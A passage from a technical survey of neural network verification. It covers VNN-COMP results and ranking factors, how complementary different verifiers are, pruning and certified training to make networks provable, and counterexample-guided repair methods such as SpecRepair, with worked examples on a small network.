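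CORA finished behind NNV but was stronger on the 13 benchmarks for which it has results, scoring 1,055.5 points to NNV's total of about 923. NNV finished ahead because it earned about 227 points on benchmarks where CORA has no results. NNV's score may also include some probabilistic proofs. n2v found more counterexamples than NNV (1,045 against 963) but fewer proofs (632 against 1,028). This was n2v's first contest, so its developers may still be catching up with the older tool.

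NeVer2, the graphical tool built on pyNeVer, last appears in the 2024 results. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, put it sixth of eight, with 262.3 points out of a possible 1,200 and 848 questions solved. It entered four of the 12 regular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proofs | Counterexamples | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
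| TLLVerifyBench | 23 | 9 | 32 | 100.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 121 | 40 | 186 | 86.6 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 466 | 1,080 | 58.1 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 17 | 11 | 180 | 17.7 |

NeVer2 later fell from sixth place to eighth. The organisers had penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for giving correct answers in a slightly wrong format. When they corrected this, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second, and CORA also overtook NeVer2.

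NeVer2 solved more questions than NNV, which solved 736 and came fifth in the original ranking with 530 points. On ACAS Xu, NeVer2 solved 161 questions and NNV solved 97. NNV still scored twice as many points as NeVer2, mainly because it had results for nine benchmarks. NeVer2 could handle only feed-forward ReLU networks at the time, which excluded it from most of the track.

NeVer2 also had trouble with larger networks. It settled 28 of the 180 questions about CORA's image classifiers, which have seven layers of 250 neurons, while α,β-CROWN settled 158. NeVer2 got a full score on TLLVerifyBench, but slowly. It took about 410 seconds per question on the last four networks, while α,β-CROWN took at most 12.

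That full score is also doubtful. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA each reported 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples for the same 32 questions. If those 17 counterexamples were valid, at least eight of NeVer2's 23 proofs were wrong, and the penalties should have reduced its score on the benchmark to 0 and its total to about 162. But the 2024 rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the limits, which might explain some of the contradictions.

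Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the remaining seven, which do not include NeVer2. NeVer2 did not take part in 2026 either. Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent, a member of the 2024 NeVer2 team, entered another tool, Bright, that year.

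### Comparing one year with another

The final order in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. All seven tools returned in 2026 and finished in almost the same order. PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT because of the penalties, and NNV overtook CORA, which has results for fewer benchmarks. In 2025, NNV and nnenum were so close that an alternative scoring method would have reversed their order.

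Scores from different years are not on the same scale. The highest possible total was 1,200 in 2024, 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026, and the organisers score every tool relative to that year's best. PyRAT's average score per benchmark fell from 83 in 2024 to 76 in 2026, although the tool had improved on several benchmarks used in both years.

Counts from a benchmark that has stayed the same, or nearly so, give a better idea of progress:

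| Benchmark | Tool | Solved in 2024 | Solved in 2026 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | NNV | 97 | 177 | 186 |
| safeNLP | NNV | 331 | 899 | 1,080 |
| safeNLP | PyRAT | 863 | 1,047 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | α,β-CROWN | 84 | 123 | 200 |

Factors other than better algorithms may explain some of this. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 but used one in 2026. NNV added its probabilistic method between the first and last of these contests.

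### What does a place in the ranking depend on?

A verifier's overall rank depends heavily on how many benchmarks it takes part in. Bright came seventh, but it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and has results for just 11 benchmarks. On those 11 it scored 1,000.5 points, compared with about 995 for PyRAT, which came third overall, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer PyRAT for networks of that kind. The ranking table also lists average scores, but these are not a fair substitute for totals because they reward teams for skipping hard benchmarks.

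The entrants also vote on which benchmarks count. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote but fewer than half. This rule could keep problems that few tools can handle out of the regular track, but in 2026 that track included the traffic sign benchmark, on which only three tools solved anything. In 2024, that benchmark, the vision transformers and VGGNet16 were in the extended track. Moving them into the regular track favoured tools that support many kinds of network.

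Entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular ones, but the results suggest this gave it no advantage. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 benchmarks from other groups and lost points only on three of its own. On the seven, Vibecheck scored 646 points to α,β-CROWN's 644. Without them, the top four would have finished in the same order.

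The entrants and organisers also overlap, since six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report worked on a competing tool. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recalculate the ranking.

Tuning is harder to correct for. Developers may choose different settings for each benchmark, as NNV's developers do with the stage at which their analysis starts. A user with a new network has no such settings to copy. NeuralSAT's fourth place is informative because its developers say it runs without any tuning. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future contests.

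König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight verifiers with their default settings. An earlier version of α,β-CROWN solved 1,828 of 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. BaDNB, which had come third in the 2021 contest, solved 2,332. These versions are too old to show which tool is better now, but the experiment shows that the contest's winner, without tuning, is not the best choice for every set of networks.

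Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline, and its results show roughly how much an advanced verifier adds. The tool never splits a problem. On a machine with no graphics processor, it solved 46% of the regular questions and finished ahead of three other tools that scored points, all of them more elaborate. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the leading tools' extra methods mostly help with proving that a property is true.

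Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. One candidate is the malware classification benchmark, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 questions. On LinearizeNN, SuperSimple solved only 15 of 60 questions, but nine tools solved all 60, so this benchmark no longer separates the stronger verifiers.

### Do different verifiers solve different questions?

Two tools that solve the same number of questions may solve the same ones or quite different ones. This matters to anyone who could run several verifiers in parallel and accept the first answer.

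König uses two measures of what a verifier adds to such a group. Let s(V) be the number of questions that at least one verifier in the group V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of questions that the group would lose without it:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average number of new questions that v solves when it joins the group. The average covers every possible order in which the verifiers could join one at a time.

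Suppose, with invented numbers, that P and Q both solve questions 1 to 8 and R solves only questions 9 and 10. P and Q each have a marginal contribution of 0, because the other solves the same questions, and R has a marginal contribution of 2. But removing both P and Q would leave eight questions unsolved. The Shapley value accounts for this overlap by dividing the credit for each question equally among the verifiers that solve it. P adds eight questions if it joins before Q and none if it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Q's is also 4, and R's is 2.

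König applied both measures to 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images for each and up to an hour per question. These are the results for five verifiers without graphics processors on 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
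| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 |
| BaB | 358 | 23 | 118 |

VeriNet solved the most questions but had the smallest marginal contribution. BaB solved the fewest, but it was the only tool to solve 23 of them. Together the five tools solved 1,913 questions, only 42 of which were solved by all five.

The three verifiers that used graphics processors also complemented each other. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN again solved the most questions, 2,247 of 2,500, but none that both of the others missed. On the colour photographs, BaDNB solved 250 questions that neither of the others did.

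Splitting the time between two tools would bring only modest gains. König calculated that giving VeriNet and nnenum half an hour each per question would solve 1,817 of the digit questions, 1% more than giving VeriNet the full hour. For the colour photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together would solve 963, 5% more than Neurify alone. Some of the differences between tools come from input formats. Most of the digit questions that Neurify missed involved networks whose format it could not read.

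The published counts from the 2026 contest partly fit the same pattern. On the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, PyRAT found 40 proofs and no counterexamples, while vibecheck found 34 proofs and four counterexamples, so each solved questions that the other missed. But α,β-CROWN solved all 50, so neither tool would have added to its results.

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN left 209 questions without a correct answer, so the other tools together could add at most that many. At least 77 of the 209 are vision transformer questions that count as solved only if ACT's proofs are right. Vibecheck also found at least one counterexample in the TinyImageNet benchmark that α,β-CROWN missed. Someone who already runs a well-tuned α,β-CROWN is therefore unlikely to settle many more questions like those in the contest by adding a second verifier, though it can still help expose an error.

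## Can training make a network easier to verify?

Two networks of similar accuracy can have very different numbers of unstable ReLUs, and the one with fewer is easier to verify. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, each unstable ReLU removed halves the worst-case work for an exact method, so removing ten cuts it by a factor of about a thousand.

Developers can lower the number of unstable ReLUs by removing parts of the network or by changing the loss that training minimises. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues did both in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). Setting more of the weights to zero alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and training for stable ReLUs then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

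### Removing weights and neurons

In interval arithmetic, an input with range l to u and weight w adds |w|·(u − l) to the width of a neuron's range, so a weight of zero adds nothing. In the small network, z1 = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Deleting the connection from x2 to z1 leaves z1 = x1, which is never negative, so the first ReLU becomes stable and the verifier has only one left to split. But the deletion also changes y from the distance between the two inputs to the larger of them, so at (1, 1) the network outputs 1 instead of 0.

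Pruning methods therefore look for parts that the network hardly uses. The two methods in NeVer 2.0 both train the network, remove the least important parts and train again to recover lost accuracy. For weight pruning, the least important parts are the smallest weights. For neuron pruning (network slimming), they are the neurons with the smallest γ, a learned factor by which a batch normalisation layer multiplies each neuron's value. During the first round of training, the loss includes an extra penalty,

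λ · Σ|γ|,

which pushes the factors of unimportant neurons towards zero. Because some verifiers cannot read batch normalisation layers, a last step merges each one into the linear layer before it.

### The NeVer 2.0 experiment

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They used two network designs, one with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and one with 128, 64 and 32. They trained each design on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and pruned the networks at three strengths. Guidotti and colleagues also presented these results as the first test of the NeVer 2.0 prototype.

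The verifiers had 600 seconds per question to look for an adversarial example in which no pixel changed by more than 0.1. MIPVerify and ERAN had 20 questions per network. Marabou had 19, because the researchers could only ask it about one wrong class at a time. These are the results for the smaller network on MNIST:

| Version | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
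|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron pruning, light | 83 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Neuron pruning, medium | 55 | 97.5% | 20.4% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Neuron pruning, strong | 27 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16* | 20 |
| Weight pruning, light | 112 | 98.4% | 35.7% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight pruning, medium | 112 | 98.3% | 34.6% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight pruning, strong | 112 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5* | 14 |

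Strong neuron pruning made nearly every question solvable but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Strong weight pruning removed 90% of the weights without losing accuracy, but it helped the verifiers less. The researchers explain that these verifiers need extra variables and constraints for every ReLU, and a zero weight removes only some arithmetic. When they ran ERAN without its exact solver, arithmetic made up most of the work, and weight pruning helped more than neuron pruning. Weight pruning cut the average time per question from 2.12 to 0.23 seconds, and neuron pruning cut it to 0.40 seconds.

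The asterisks mark numerical problems. In some runs MIPVerify returned "not a number", and its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices caused this. Marabou had a similar problem on other networks, where it sometimes stopped immediately and returned "not satisfiable". The researchers counted all these runs as timeouts. This was prudent because they already had adversarial examples for some of the images.

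The penalty on γ may matter more than deleting neurons. With the strongest penalty and no neurons removed, the network had 96.1% accuracy, and ERAN solved all 20 questions while MIPVerify solved 15. A neuron with γ = 0 gives the same output for every input, so the solver can drop its ReLU. The solver's logs support this explanation, since its problems had less than a quarter as many integer variables after the penalty as after weight pruning.

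Results on the larger network depended on how many neurons were left after pruning. Strong pruning left 44 neurons, and the tools solved 18, 14 and 19 of the MNIST questions. Medium pruning left 111, almost as many as in the unpruned smaller network, and the tools solved 0, 0 and 1. The experiment didn't include a network trained with 27 or 44 neurons from the start, so it doesn't show that pruning is better than training a small network.

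The results also don't show that pruning makes networks safer, because the published counts of solved questions combine proofs with counterexamples. On MNIST, strong neuron pruning cut the share of images that withstood a simple attack from 32% to 17%, so at least some of the gain in provability came with a loss of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness was low throughout and showed no clear pattern.

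*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) confirms the effect on speed. It reports that, across more than 1,000 networks, pruning made exact optimisation 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the most complex networks. The task is to find the input with the best output rather than to prove a property, but it uses the same kind of mixed-integer program as MIPVerify. Pruning helped by removing whole-number variables and tightening the limits l and u on the remaining neurons.

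### Training on worst-case bounds

Pruning takes no account of the property to be proved. Certified training builds the property, usually local robustness, into the loss. Ideally the loss would be L*, the largest loss on any input in the allowed region around a training example. Computing L* exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods use two substitutes:

L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver.

The adversarial loss L_adv is the loss on the worst input that an attack finds. It may be too low, because the attack can miss a worse one. The verified loss L_ver comes from a bound on the whole region, so it may be too high. To compute it, the training program finds a lower limit m_i on the margin between the correct class's score and the score of each wrong class i. With the usual classification loss, this gives

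L_ver = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i)).

If L_ver is below ln 2, about 0.693, every m_i must be positive, which proves the network robust on that region.

In the small network's example, the input (0.5, 0.5) has the label "close", which requires y to be at most 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 − y. At that point y is 0, and the ordinary loss is 0.474. If each input may move by 0.1, y can reach 0.2, so L* is 0.554. Interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately and gives y an upper bound of 0.4, so L_ver is 0.644, which is still low enough for a proof.

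At a radius of 0.15, the interval bound on y rises to 0.6 and L_ver to 0.744. The proof fails, although the true value of y never exceeds 0.3. Training would then adjust the network to correct an error that does not exist. It could lower both output weights to 0.8, which reduces the bound to 0.48 and restores the proof. But a pair of inputs that differ by 0.6 would then also get an output of 0.48, and the network would wrongly label them "close". Training for provability can therefore reduce accuracy.

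The original method, interval bound propagation (IBP) training, mixes the verified loss with the ordinary loss L:

(1 − κ)·L + κ·L_ver.

The weight κ starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 or 1 during training, while the radius grows from 0 to its final value. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, replaced the ordinary loss with the adversarial one. Their MTL-IBP loss is

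(1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver.

In the example with radius 0.1, if the attack finds the worst input, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.599. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) Training with α near 0 produces networks that are hard to verify even with branch and bound. With α near 1, a quick interval calculation can often verify the network, but its ordinary accuracy is lower. The best α therefore depends on the verifier, and a weaker verifier needs a larger α.

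Training with intervals means using the loosest bounds available, but they are quick to compute, which matters because training needs them for every example in every pass through the data. De Palma and colleagues also point to earlier findings that tighter bounds produce losses that are harder to minimise. In their own experiments, a closer approximation of L* did not always give a better network.

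### CORA's set-based training

CORA trains with zonotopes instead of intervals. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, compute the loss for each training example from the position and the size of its output zonotope:

(1 − τ)·L(centre) + (τ/ε)·size.

Here ε is the radius of the input region, and τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. A zonotope's size is the square root of the sum of all squared noise coefficients, divided by the number of outputs. For the small network on the full square, the earlier zonotope was y = 0.5 + 0.25ε3 + 0.25ε4, so its centre is 0.5 and its size is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35.

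IBP training uses the gradient of the loss at one worst-case output. Koller and colleagues compute a different gradient for each point in the output set, and the size term pulls all the points towards the centre. A smaller output set is less likely to touch a wrong class and reduces the verifier's approximation error. Each step takes more computation than in ordinary training because the program must propagate all the noise coefficients through the network.

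They compared their method with IBP training, with SABR, which applies interval bounds to a smaller box around an adversarial example, and with TRADES, which trains only against attacks. The table counts an image as "proved" if a single zonotope pass, without splitting, proved it robust. The radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value change by up to two steps out of 255.

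| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST proved | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 withstood attack | CIFAR-10 proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.4% | 0% | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% |
| IBP | 97.8% | 95.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 97.9% | 92.8% | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 98.8% | 95.9% | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

On CIFAR-10, set-based training kept more accuracy than the interval methods and had about the same proved share. It failed on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where its proved share was 0.02%, against 3.7% for SABR. The test also favours networks that suit a quick zonotope check, and a stronger verifier could change the ranking. In a separate MNIST test, increasing τ from 0 to 0.1 raised the proved share from 89.4% to 94.0% but lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. At 0.3, both were lower than at 0.1.

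### How hard are certified networks to verify?

Even networks trained to be easier to verify can be too hard for a strong verifier. Ladner and colleagues report results for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for it with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

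| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
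| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, or about 5%. Those checks alone add up to more than 800 hours of computing.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network was more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy, possibly because the verifier had more trouble with the larger network. The timeouts leave open which network is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. At 8/255 there were too few timeouts to make much difference.

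The competition used only 60 of these questions, ten per network. For each network, Kaulen chose three questions that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, so the benchmark is much harder than a random sample. Only four tools proved any of the properties: α,β-CROWN proved 27, vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6.

### What does provability cost?

The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images, which falls steeply as the radius grows. In Kaulen's data, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, against 16% for the one trained for 2/255. A user has to decide whether a guarantee against larger changes is worth the extra errors.

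Training only against attacks avoids much of this loss of accuracy but gives up the guarantee. The TRADES network on CIFAR-10 was far more accurate than the others in its table and withstood the attack on 67% of images, yet the quick check could not prove it robust on any of them. It probably is robust on some, but identifying them would require a stronger verifier. De Palma and colleagues describe a similar gap on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The best attack-trained network they cite withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.7% of images, while the best verified result was 9.54%, at a smaller radius of 1/255 and on reduced-size images.

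Most publications report only one compromise between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much ordinary accuracy a given method sacrifices. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead searched for each method's whole range of best compromises, the settings where neither kind of accuracy can improve without lowering the other. At small radii, SABR generally had the highest ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the much older IBP training was still among the best methods, so years of research had brought little progress in that setting.

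Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings using the test images, which should be kept for the final measurement. When the team chose settings on separate images, every method did worse on the test set.

Long verification runs added little to such comparisons. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the set of best compromises unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want certified training to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on longer time limits to certify a few more images.

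## How does repair by retraining on counterexamples work?

Certified training tries to make a network provable before anyone runs a verifier. Repair starts later, when a verifier has already found an input that breaks the property. Guidotti calls retraining on such counterexamples the straightforward method, and NeVer used a version of it. The loop has four steps:

1. A verifier looks for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the repair ends.
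2. The program adds the counterexample to a list.
3. It trains the network further, with a loss that also counts the errors on the list, until the network handles every listed input correctly.
4. It returns to the first step with the new network.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the aim as an optimisation problem:

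minimise J(θ) such that f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x.

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, and J measures what the repair should preserve, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The function f is negative when the network's output at x breaks the property. The condition on f amounts to infinitely many conditions, one for each input, and no training program can handle them all. The loop replaces them with the few on its list and uses the verifier to check whether those were enough.

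### A repair by hand

The small network's output is y = v1·h1 + v2·h2, where both weights start at 1, and the repair may change only v1 and v2. Property B requires y to be at most 0.8.

- In the first round, the verifier returns (1, 0). There h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so y equals v1, and the smallest correction sets v1 to 0.8.
- In the second round, it returns (0, 1), where y equals v2 and is still 1. The list now holds both inputs, and the smallest correction sets v2 to 0.8 as well.
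- In the third round, the verifier finds a proof. One of the two neurons is always zero and the other is at most 1, so y is at most 0.8.

No other choice of the two weights satisfies property B with a smaller change. Boetius and colleagues prove more generally that if every round finds the best weights for its list and the loop ends, the final weights are also the best for the whole property, because adding conditions can never improve the best achievable J. But they are the best only among the networks that the repair can choose from. Retraining never adds a neuron, so it cannot produce the repair from the first section, where an extra neuron caps y at 0.8 and changes far fewer outputs.

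### SpecRepair

In practice, training programs minimise a loss and cannot directly enforce a condition. The tool *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) instead turns each counterexample into a penalty.

SpecRepair first translates the property into a satisfaction function, which is negative exactly when an output breaks the property. For property B it is 0.8 − y. If a property makes several demands at once, the function takes the smallest of their values, and if any one of several conditions is enough, it takes the largest. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, becomes

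max(the other four scores) − score(clear of conflict).

A general-purpose optimiser then searches the allowed inputs for the lowest value of this function. It only runs the network, without translating it into logic, so it can handle large networks, but it can miss counterexamples. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing the search to the lowest value, which is the worst violation, led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first negative value.

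For retraining, SpecRepair adds one term per counterexample to the network's original loss:

loss(θ) + Σ μ_i · max(0, −f(θ, x_i)).

Each penalty weight μ_i starts at 1. If a counterexample survives a round of training, SpecRepair doubles its weight and trains again.

The small network shows why doubling works. Suppose the ordinary loss is (v1 − 1)², which pulls v1 back towards its original value. With the counterexample (1, 0), the loss becomes

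(v1 − 1)² + μ · max(0, v1 − 0.8).

Boetius and colleagues started μ at 1/16 in their later experiments. With that value, this loss is lowest at v1 = 0.97. Doubling μ moves the lowest point to 0.94, doubling it again moves it to 0.875, and a third doubling, to μ = 1/2, moves it to exactly 0.8. Further doubling would change nothing, because the penalty is zero once v1 reaches 0.8. So the penalty doesn't have to be enormous to remove a counterexample completely, and it doesn't push the weight further than necessary.

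When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, SpecRepair calls the verifier ERAN. If ERAN finds one, retraining resumes. According to Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, one call to the verifier is usually enough.

The SpecRepair paper compares SpecRepair with three other tools. nRepair sends inputs that break the property to an altered copy of the network. DL2 builds logical rules into the training loss but doesn't check the result, so the researchers checked its networks with ERAN afterwards. Minimal modification solves for new weights directly, but it timed out on every ACAS Xu case and so isn't in the table. Each image case required local robustness around one image, with a radius of 0.03.

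| Cases | Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (36) | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 |
| | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 |
| | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 |
| MNIST (100) | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 |
| CIFAR-10 (100) | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 |
| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 |

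The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so accuracy there means agreement with the original network on random inputs. nRepair fixed one more case than SpecRepair, but it preserved only the recommended advisory, not the scores behind it. Those scores changed by about 2,000 in the median case, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. All the successful repairs were for property 2. No tool repaired any of the other three cases, which involved property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties.

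SpecRepair's results also include an outlier that the median doesn't show. One repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Its best scores were probably almost tied on most inputs, so a tiny shift was enough to change the advisory.

On MNIST the repairs were reliable but reduced accuracy. Making the network robust around a single image lowered its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points from the original 97.8%, or about 180 more errors on the 10,000 test images. SpecRepair could also repair the network for several images at once. It succeeded on all ten groups of ten images and on three of four groups of 25, with median accuracies of 93.1% and 93.5%, while nRepair failed on every group.

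SpecRepair did worse on CIFAR-10, where five repairs failed, six ran out of time and ERAN could not decide one. DL2 repaired every case but took six times as long and ended with a lower accuracy. nRepair was not tested because it cannot handle convolutional networks. Both SpecRepair and DL2 ended with accuracies above the original network's, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give as 58.6%. The extra training apparently improved accuracy, so it is impossible to tell how much the repair itself reduced it.

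The large loss of accuracy on MNIST may not be typical of the method. Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair's retraining, with a smaller starting penalty, to repair another MNIST network on groups of 25 images, and the median accuracy stayed at about 97.5%.

### Building a certified network from scratch

The same loop can start without a trained network. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin start with a dataset and a property, then alternate training and verification until the verifier proves that the network satisfies the property. They train a new network from random weights in every round, so only the dataset carries information from earlier rounds.

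The program uses the solver Gurobi to find up to 50 counterexamples per round. Nobody has labelled these inputs, so before adding them to the training data, the program calculates a correct output for each one by making the smallest change to the network's output that satisfies the property. The test case is a household robot whose network scores eight actions for how appropriate they are. One property requires mopping to have the lowest score when a child is within 0.6 metres. Suppose the network gives mopping 4 and vacuuming 3, and everything else scores higher. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, moves both to 3.5. The program then creates 20 random variations of each corrected example and keeps those that satisfy the property.

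Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network designs with three learning rates each and obtained a certified network every time. For the property about children, this took 16 to 65 rounds and between 14 minutes and two and a half hours. The error on test data hardly changed, going from about 0.06 to at most 0.067.

A second property requires that mopping close to a person never score higher than mopping close to an animal. Some designs satisfied it after two rounds. The slowest needed 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. Part of such an increase is unavoidable, because the human judgments in the dataset break the two properties in 1.5% and 2.7% of cases. The networks were also very small, with at most 100 hidden neurons.

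### Retraining on the whole unsafe region

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that calculates all inputs violating the property before retraining, because one counterexample gives little information about how far the fault extends. The method splits the input set wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, as the exact star-set method does. The network is linear on each resulting piece, so the unsafe part of a piece has flat faces, and the worst violation is always at one of its corners. The method adds every corner of the unsafe parts to the training data, each paired with the nearest safe output plus a tiny margin.

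Property B fails in two triangles. One has corners at (0.8, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), and the other is its mirror image. The first round of retraining includes both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the loop no longer has to find them one after the other.

Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks for HorizontalCAS, an aircraft system from the ACAS Xu family whose training data is public. Eleven of the networks broke at least one of three properties, and the method repaired all eleven. Nine repairs took less than a minute and the longest took 18 minutes. The repairs changed accuracy by −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points, and most networks became slightly more accurate.

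Retraining on counterexamples also repaired networks that land a simulated rocket. These networks learn by trial and error, so there is no dataset of correct outputs to extend. Instead, the program starts practice landings from the corners of the unsafe region and penalises every unsafe action. All 15 runs, five for each of three networks, produced a network that satisfied both properties. The average reward changed by between −16.5% and +8.8%. Repairing a network to satisfy one property occasionally made it violate the other, probably because the two properties cover neighbouring situations but require opposite actions. This didn't happen with HorizontalCAS, where the properties cover situations that are far apart.

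The method is limited to networks with few inputs. Yang and colleagues reduce the number of pieces by discarding those that a quick approximation proves safe, but the number of corners is also a problem. The set of allowed changes to an MNIST image is a box with 2^784 corners, even before the first ReLU splits it.

### Does the loop always end?

In the repair by hand, the verifier returned the worst counterexample each time. With only the output weights free to change, the worst violation of property B always lies at (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the loop could not last longer than it did. Boetius and colleagues turn this kind of argument into proofs for simple models and show that it fails for others:

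| What the loop repairs | Allowed inputs | Verifier returns | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear model | Bounded, with flat faces | The worst counterexample | Yes |
| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | A box | The worst counterexample, at a corner | Yes |
| A neural network | Bounded | The worst counterexample | Unknown |
| A neural network | Unbounded | The worst counterexample | No |
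| Any model, even a linear one | Bounded | Any counterexample | No |

The two positive results also require the property to be linear. They hold because the worst violation lies at a corner of the input set, which has finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, the repaired model is correct there, so if the verifier returns that corner again, nothing is left to repair. When there are few corners, a program can skip the loop and impose all the conditions at once. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear models with one input, which look up positions in a database, and satisfied 97% of the specifications at the looser of two error limits, compared with 94% for SpecRepair.

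In a full network the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the input set and can move whenever the weights change, so there is no finite list to exhaust. With an unbounded input set, it can even run away. Suppose a property requires

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1

for every real number x, and the repair tries to keep ReLU(−θ) small. At θ = 0 the verifier returns x = 0, and the cheapest correction is θ = 1. The next counterexample is x = 1, which leads to θ = 2, and so on for ever. Setting θ to −1 would have satisfied the property everywhere.

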